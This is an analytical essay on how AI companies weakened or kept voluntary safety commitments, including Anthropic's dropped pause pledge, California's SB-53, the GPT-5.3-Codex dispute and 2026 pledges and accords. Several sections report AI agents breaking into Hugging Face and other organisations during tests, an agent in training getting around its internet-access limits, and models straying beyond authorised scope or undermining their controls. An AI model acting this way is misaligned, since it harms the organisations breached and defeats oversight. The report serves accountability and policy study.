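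Anthropic also maintained that it had always intended the policy to be "a living document". That is true, and every version allowed for exceptions, but the exceptions became broader. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader of the 2023 policy would have had little reason to think that Anthropic could drop the promise because of ordinary competition.

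### What people relied on

Few of Anthropic's critics wanted it to pause just because it had once promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. thezvi agreed. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change openly, before it had to choose between the policy and a release, but argued that a company should face the consequences of breaking a promise even when it is right to break it.

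This reaction is unusually close to an audience cost in the strict sense. Most people who objected to OpenAI's treatment of its safety team disliked both the policy and the broken promise. Several of Anthropic's critics accepted much of its new policy, at least as a description of what the company would really do, but objected to how it had used the old one.

Their best evidence is a written exchange from the policy's early days. A critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He quoted the sentence that committed Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions for pausing, not that Anthropic would never change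 them.

Hubinger's defence fits the wording of his reply, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would stop, and a threshold that the company can move when it reaches it doesn't answer that. If Hubinger had said in the same reply that Anthropic might withdraw the commitment rather than act on it, the critic's complaint would have looked reasonable.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, meant to hold the company even if it was later tempted to break it. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. He says Karnofsky was an exception and had always described the policy as less binding. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have thought it was a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

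The evidence gets thinner as the claims get more serious:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publicly promised to pause | The policy's own text from 2023 |
| A senior employee defended the promise as clear | Hubinger's written replies |
| Employees privately described it as binding | Habryka's account of conversations with people he doesn't name |
| Anthropic gained goodwill from the promise | An inference by Habryka and thezvi, and a plausible one |
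| People took jobs or gave support because of it | General statements by critics, with few specifics |

Karnofsky has said he was surprised by how few concrete examples he had seen of who made a promise, what they promised, and who made an important decision because of it. He has a point about the last row. A researcher who turned down another job because Anthropic had promised to pause would be strong evidence of harm, and so would a donor or legislator who dropped a demand for that reason. Such people may well exist, but they would have little to gain by coming forward, particularly if they still work at Anthropic.

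Anthropic had already disappointed some critics once before. Ruben Bloom recalled employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier" of AI capabilities, then pointing to its safety framework instead after the company had started pushing it. Most of the evidence for the earlier promise comes from private conversations, and thezvi concedes that people may have garbled it when repeating it. But he says that he believed it himself, and that Anthropic must have known how many others did and never corrected them.

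By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Anthropic could not lose his trust by dropping the pause commitment because he had none, but it could disappoint people who had defended it to sceptics like him.

Habryka had also set up a prediction market where people could bet on whether Anthropic's commitments would one day force it to pause, after Hubinger suggested there was a substantial chance they would. After the rewrite, bettors put the chance at about zero. This is one of the few numerical estimates of the promise's credibility, though it reflects what bettors expected of Anthropic and does not measure any loss to the company.

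### GovAI's change of mind

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They feared that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it, and breaking the promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They didn't expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and then justifies the release.

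They became more positive after studying the details, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. As they see it, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, say why, and offer something else. They preferred the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

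Anthropic could also have kept strong safeguards as the default and moved the exception from a footnote into the main text, specifying how close and how careless a rival would have to be. Anthropic would still have been tempted to play down its own contribution to the risk, but the same is true under version 3.0, since it may justify a release by comparing its risks with everyone else's. With an explicit exception, however, the company would have had to announce that it was using one.

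Williams and Freund still had several reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggested some easy promises it could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. Their final judgement depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and on whether other companies copy its transparency or only its weaker commitments.

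### Press, staff, other developers and officials

According to thezvi, almost all the mainstream coverage presented the rewrite as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promise. He cites the Wall Street Journal's headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and thinks this framing oversimplifies the change but isn't wrong. Hardly anyone outside the field had noticed the previous spring when Anthropic redefined which insiders it guarded against, because that change took a paragraph to explain, while a company dropping its promise to stop was easy to understand.

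Journalists had to work out for themselves that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic explains at length why the old approach had failed, but never uses the word "pause". The policy's change log, which had listed the differences in earlier versions one by one, calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement.

The employees who spoke publicly mostly defended the change. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and was trying to find out which firm commitments would have the most influence now. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it. Hubinger said that people should now put less faith in the original theory behind these policies, which depended on governments turning them into regulation.

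No one is confirmed to have left Anthropic because of the rewrite. OpenAI's safety researchers had more immediate cause to leave in 2024, because they couldn't get the chips they needed for their work. At Anthropic, the existing safeguards stayed in place, and the dropped promise concerned models the company hadn't built. Some employees may also have weighed the change against Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that week, in which even thezvi credits the company with standing up for its beliefs. Anyone who resigned later in the year could have had many other reasons, so only their own explanation would connect the departure to the pause commitment.

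Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worried that some would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. OpenAI had little need for an excuse, because since April 2025 it had allowed itself to weaken its commitments in response to careless rivals. If a developer deleted its own promise to stop and cited Anthropic's reasoning, that would be a clear sign of imitation. A vaguer framework would be weaker evidence, because the company might have written it anyway.

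Officials had no obvious way to penalise Anthropic for the change, because the RSP remained voluntary and Anthropic's own rules allowed the company to revise it. The company covers its legal duties, including those under California's new law, in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, released on 2 April, responded to readers who had found parts of the policy unclear. Anthropic added that it remained free, as it always had been, to pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Any company is free to stop work on its own product, so the addition is reassuring about Anthropic's attitude but doesn't oblige it to pause.

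Version 3.2, released on 29 April, strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may now request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, however capable the models are. It must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. This partly addresses the narrow conditions that trigger a review, although a review requested by the Trust may stay private.

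On 26 May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It had covered models that significantly help a capable team to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. It now covers models that can help such a team make a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, or worse, by replacing an expert the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. The new threshold includes less destructive weapons but requires more help from the model, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's models would reach it sooner or later than the old one.

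Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, changed who sees the full Risk Reports. In February Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff with regular security clearance, and it relied on them to object if the public version left out too much. It now promises them only a lightly redacted version, with the full text going to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

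The most technical change may matter most, because it affects when a model counts as highly capable and so when the promises to delay apply. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

The policy's example of "double" starts from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If chips became scarce, progress without AI's help might fall to half its old speed, or 3 times a year, and AI might bring it back up to 9. AI would then have doubled the speed of progress compared with what people would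 have managed alone, but this would not cross the threshold under version 3.4 because the overall pace would not have changed.

Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress doesn't qualify. That is a sensible definition of runaway progress, but even if progress doesn't speed up, a model that does half of a company's research gives that company a large advantage and has many chances to sabotage its successors. Anthropic addresses sabotage separately in the policy, through reports, but doesn't promise to delay.

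By 2 April Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals: launching the moonshot security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. Its public log listed no missed goals up to 26 May. Anthropic met both goals within 37 days of publishing the roadmap, so the work was probably well advanced when it set them, and launching a project is much easier than making it succeed. The later goals, such as outperforming hundreds of outside testers, will better test whether the prospect of public embarrassment can motivate Anthropic as the threat of a pause used to.

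### Calvin and Amodei in October 2026

The change was still losing Anthropic some goodwill in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included it in a list of the company's failings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company by listing sacrifices it had made for safety.

Such a list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives things up for safety, but it is less useful to people who relied on the pause commitment. They wanted to know in advance what the company would do under pressure, and past sacrifices only help them guess. thezvi had already drawn this distinction in April, when he saw much more hope in an AI company taking a particular stand now than in its promise to take one later.

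## 2025 to 2026: lawmakers turn some promises into legal duties

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB-53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks or risk a fine, but it also lets them rewrite those frameworks to promise less. It had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026.

### What SB-53 requires

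The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a developer of such models had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it runs internally. The law leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer, so companies with stricter frameworks have more legal duties.

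SB-53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The companies had already promised in Seoul to explain such changes, and the law adds a deadline and a fine. But nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model that day and publish its justification on 31 March. The law doesn't make clear whether the old framework would still bind the company in the meantime.

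SB-53 is stricter about safety reports. A large developer must publish one no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Applied to the earlier cases, the law would have caught some of them:

| What the company did | Position if SB-53 had applied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gave its safety team less compute than the team expected | Lawful, unless OpenAI had put the pledge in its framework |
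| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days before its model card | A violation if the release counted as deployment |
| OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card | A violation if training used more than 10^26 operations |
| OpenAI reportedly never ran the tests on fine-tuned models that it had promised | A violation |
| OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks to ask less | Lawful, with the new text and a justification within 30 days |

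Under SB-53, a company doesn't "deploy" a model if it gives others access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google might have tried that defence, but would have struggled to apply it to a model open to all its free users. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it had better models, would have been irrelevant, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a large developer. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If delaying a launch by a week to finish tests cost it even 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose nearly $4 million, so a single fine would not persuade it to wait. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, though the law doesn't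 specify how to count them, and a public lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine.

The law may also discourage companies from disclosing their own violations. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had broken its voluntary policy. A company that now did the same for its legally required framework would give the attorney general evidence against itself.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

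Other governments have passed laws that differ mainly in who checks the developer and how much they can fine it.

| Law | What it adds | Can a developer still weaken its framework? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A second state that requires a published framework and incident reports | Probably, because the developer writes the framework |
| Illinois's SB-315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably, but an outsider would examine the developer's conduct every year |
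| The EU's AI Act | Legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the legal duties remain |

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. That version predates the governor's decision on the bill, so the fines in the law that takes effect in 2027 may differ.

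Audits, unlike fines, address the problem that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has kept its word. For instance, an auditor could have found out whether OpenAI was testing fine-tuned versions of its models. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by weakening the framework.

That tactic is less useful under the EU's rules, which impose their own duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that deleted a safeguard from its framework would still have to show European regulators that it was managing the risk. The invented company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

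### Whether broken promises led to SB-53

SB-53 is a consequence of companies weakening their commitments only if the weakening led legislators to pass the law or make it stricter. The timing suggests it didn't. In 2024, before Google, OpenAI and xAI released models ahead of their safety reports, California's legislature had already passed a much tougher bill, SB-1047. Newsom vetoed it, but wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead.

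In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) address whether companies keep their word. They wrote that policy should give developers reasons to "create and follow through on stated safety practices", particularly where competition discourages it. They also thought it was too early to know whether the companies' public declarations would lead to real accountability. Both passages concern what companies might do. The report appeared two months after Google published its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They quote that card as evidence that models were getting better at hacking, but don't mention in that passage that it was late.

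The legislators gave their reasons in the findings at the start of the law. They warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and their closest approach to criticizing companies was to say that "not all developers" were reporting consistently and sufficiently. The missing and late model cards of 2025 may well have contributed to that finding. But it applies equally to companies that had never promised to report, and the legislators named no company, unlike the five US senators who asked OpenAI about its compute pledge in 2024.

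The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the bill shortly before it passed. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), covers the veto, the academics' report and a long series of alarming experiments, including one in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The committee complains that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth". Neither the analysis nor the statement by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gives any company's broken promise as a reason for the bill.

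The closest it comes is a passage about whistleblowers, quoted from the academics' report. An employee whose company releases a model "without following the protocol laid out in a company's safety policy" may have no legal protection for reporting it, because the company may not have broken any law. The example is hypothetical, though people had accused OpenAI of similar behaviour. SB-53 also forbids contracts that stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations to the authorities. OpenAI's old exit agreements are an obvious precedent, but the committee doesn't cite them in its discussion of whistleblowers, and they were not a safety commitment that OpenAI had weakened.

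The bill also became weaker over the spring and summer, while companies were publishing their reports late. By September 2025 legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They had also excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The committee explains that these and other changes addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators who wanted to punish the companies would have had reason to strengthen the bill, although it might have been weaker still without the bad publicity.

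Anthropic supported the bill partly because it expected promises to weaken. In a letter to the committee, it warned that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Five months later Anthropic withdrew its own pause commitment, as SB-53 allowed, and cited competition. Dario Amodei has since written that Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Because Anthropic lobbied for the law, its legal duties are a poor example of a punishment for the company.

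There were many other reasons to support SB-53. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The bill's registered supporters included trade unions and groups concerned with children's safety, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom justified state action by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The record supports describing SB-53 as a response to dangerous capabilities and patchy voluntary reporting, but not as a consequence of any company breaking or revising a promise.

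### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first alleged violation

SB-53 did make it more expensive to break a promise that remained in a framework, and OpenAI was soon accused of breaking one. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The framework called for special safeguards on models with that level of hacking ability, in case a model pursued its own goals by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. This was one of the few promises OpenAI had made stricter in April 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB-53, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

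OpenAI answered that the safeguards weren't required. In the safety report it published with the model, it said they were needed only if a model had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with the law, but OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

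The two sides therefore disagreed about the rule and about the model:

| | GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| High hacking ability alone triggers the safeguards | OpenAI needed them | OpenAI needed them |
| Only hacking ability and autonomy together trigger them | OpenAI needed them | OpenAI didn't need them |

OpenAI avoided a violation only if it is right on both points. On the first, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB-53, replied that he didn't find the documents ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity rather than admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. OpenAI's concession that the documents were ambiguous makes it hard for the company to insist that its reading was the obvious one, but it doesn't prove that the critics' reading is correct.

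On the second point, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and complex execution. This counts somewhat against OpenAI, but the same passage stresses that users can steer the model while it works, and a long task under supervision isn't necessarily evidence of autonomy.

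OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release and publishing a justification. That would have weakened the promise, at least on the critics' reading, but SB-53 would have allowed it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

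A good-faith misreading might not fully protect OpenAI. SB-53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework, although a court could presumably treat an honest mistake as less severe and set a lower fine.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No investigation has been confirmed. Even a successful case would show only that California can punish a company for breaking a promise still in its framework. The Midas Project had to find the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI's own documents.

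### Anthropic's second framework

Developers choose what to put in their legally binding frameworks, so they can leave some promises out. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which leaves its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

Calvin criticised this arrangement in October 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker alternative framework, and that the weaker framework had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. SB-53 requires a framework to describe how a developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use, but a company can describe its approach in general terms without promising any particular safeguard.

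SB-53 gives every developer a reason to keep promises out of its compliance framework. Suppose a company has made 40 specific promises, and breaking any one in the framework could bring a fine of $1 million. If it puts 10 in the framework and leaves 30 in a voluntary policy, it can break those 30 without violating the framework and rewrite them without giving California a justification. The law therefore discourages developers from making binding promises as well as from breaking them.

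Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic might have been more cautious about setting ambitious goals in the Responsible Scaling Policy if each had carried a legal risk. Without a second document, it could have reduced that risk by cutting promises from the policy, which would have left the public with even less to hold it to.

SB-53 also partly covers the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic claimed in a public Risk Report that it was using a safeguard it had switched off, the attorney general might have a case. But withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with the pause commitment, is not a false statement, so this prohibition doesn't cover it.

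Still, the arrangement differs from what Anthropic led legislators to expect. In its 2025 letter, Anthropic named the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices SB-53 would formalise, and wrote that all covered models would "be legally held to this standard". A legislator who read that could reasonably have expected the policy itself to become enforceable.

### Federal proposals and the absence of a British bill

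The US had no equivalent federal law in 2026, but on 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a broken safety promise might in principle concern it. But an inquiry into the whole industry is weak evidence that any one company's retreat prompted it. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so that disclosure can't have prompted it.

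In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. Having a model blocked would cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine, and the developer couldn't avoid the block just by deleting a safeguard from its own framework.

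Critics doubted the government would ever manage to use this power. Calvin thought the draft set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar couldn't be so high that the power was never used. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards.

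The draft would also have overridden parts of state law. SB-53 stops applying wherever federal law pre-empts it, so a federal bill could replace the duty to follow a published framework with a stricter or weaker rule. Cimino said Anthropic wanted federal standards in areas such as incident reporting and test disclosure, and would revise the draft to make clear that states kept an important role in other areas. Mowshowitz thought the draft would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no federal law.

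Accidents probably explain more of this activity than broken promises do. Anthropic had taken its threshold for catastrophic risk from California law, which sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Critics had long considered that too high. Mowshowitz argued that the balance of power had shifted because critics could now point to a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face, instead of a hypothetical one.

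Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the development of the most advanced models. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's February argument that one company can't safely slow down alone, and such a law would also restrict Anthropic's competitors. If Congress adopted it, Anthropic would again have a legal duty it had asked for.

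Britain had done less, although it had hosted the first AI safety summit and 60 of its parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, mainly to protect human rights.

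## July to November 2026: new pledges after the agent incidents

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Wang and Soni, writing for Reuters, also mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, as Amodei later acknowledged, but OpenAI and Anthropic soon slowed some of their work and made new promises.

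### Paused training and a shelved release

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached its Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for hacking. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and Axios reported that it would also rewrite its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) stayed on hold until 28 August.

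Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. On 20 September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

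OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the August pause was at least consistent with a published rule. Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment six months earlier but paused some training anyway. These pauses were mostly short and covered particular kinds of work, whereas the old commitment could have stopped a whole model. The companies still lost time against rivals, and OpenAI probably lost revenue by holding back a new model.

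### Staff pressure and the 6% figure

Some of the pressure came from employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He reportedly left because of the technology's danger, not because Anthropic had broken a promise. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning probably cost him money. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with making safety concerns mainstream. Evan Hubinger, who had once defended the pause commitment as clear, stayed at Anthropic but put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%.

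A staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" launched with more than 1,100 signatures. Amodei linked to its website in his September essay and gave his own plan the same name.

Amodei has good reason to listen to researchers. In his November essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and says that those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic should also lose some recruits if it drops a well-known promise, though he gives no figures for either effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

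In September Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one sample week in July, as Wang and Soni reported. OpenAI never gave a figure this specific for its own safety team. Anthropic's figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20% pledge, though, because it excludes the compute that serves customers. If research used half of Anthropic's total compute, for instance, safety would have received 3% of the total.

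A single week may also not be typical, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The figure is most useful as a baseline because the sample predates the autumn's promises. If Anthropic publishes the same measure for a week in 2027, outsiders can see whether the share has risen.

### The September pledge and the White House accord

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators this access.

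Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also supported the proposal, but Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

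President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
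- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to work out standards in regular meetings. They also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

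The accord brought in companies that had not pledged to admit evaluators, but it required less of OpenAI than Altman had already pledged, which was to give evaluators access like an employee's. The accord only requires a company to work with an outside evaluator, and the company can decide how much to show them.

### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had six people working inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. The arrangements differ a good deal:

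| Evaluator and company | Work agreed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and internal access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that undermine their own controls | OpenAI chooses which staff they meet and may withhold some information |
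| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring training runs and finding faults in them | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic kept fairly close to what it had promised. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported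 that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A source said Anthropic had since become more open.

OpenAI did less. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that the company approves many of the people, documents and conversations involved in the assessment. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

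The terms include some real protections. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say publicly when the company refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Four months is also a large improvement on the six days that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had on site.

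Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but found that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. If the pilots lead to permanent evaluators with fuller access, OpenAI will have kept the pledge late; otherwise, it will have replaced a strong promise with a weaker one about two months after making it.

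### The promise on the day of Anthropic's listing

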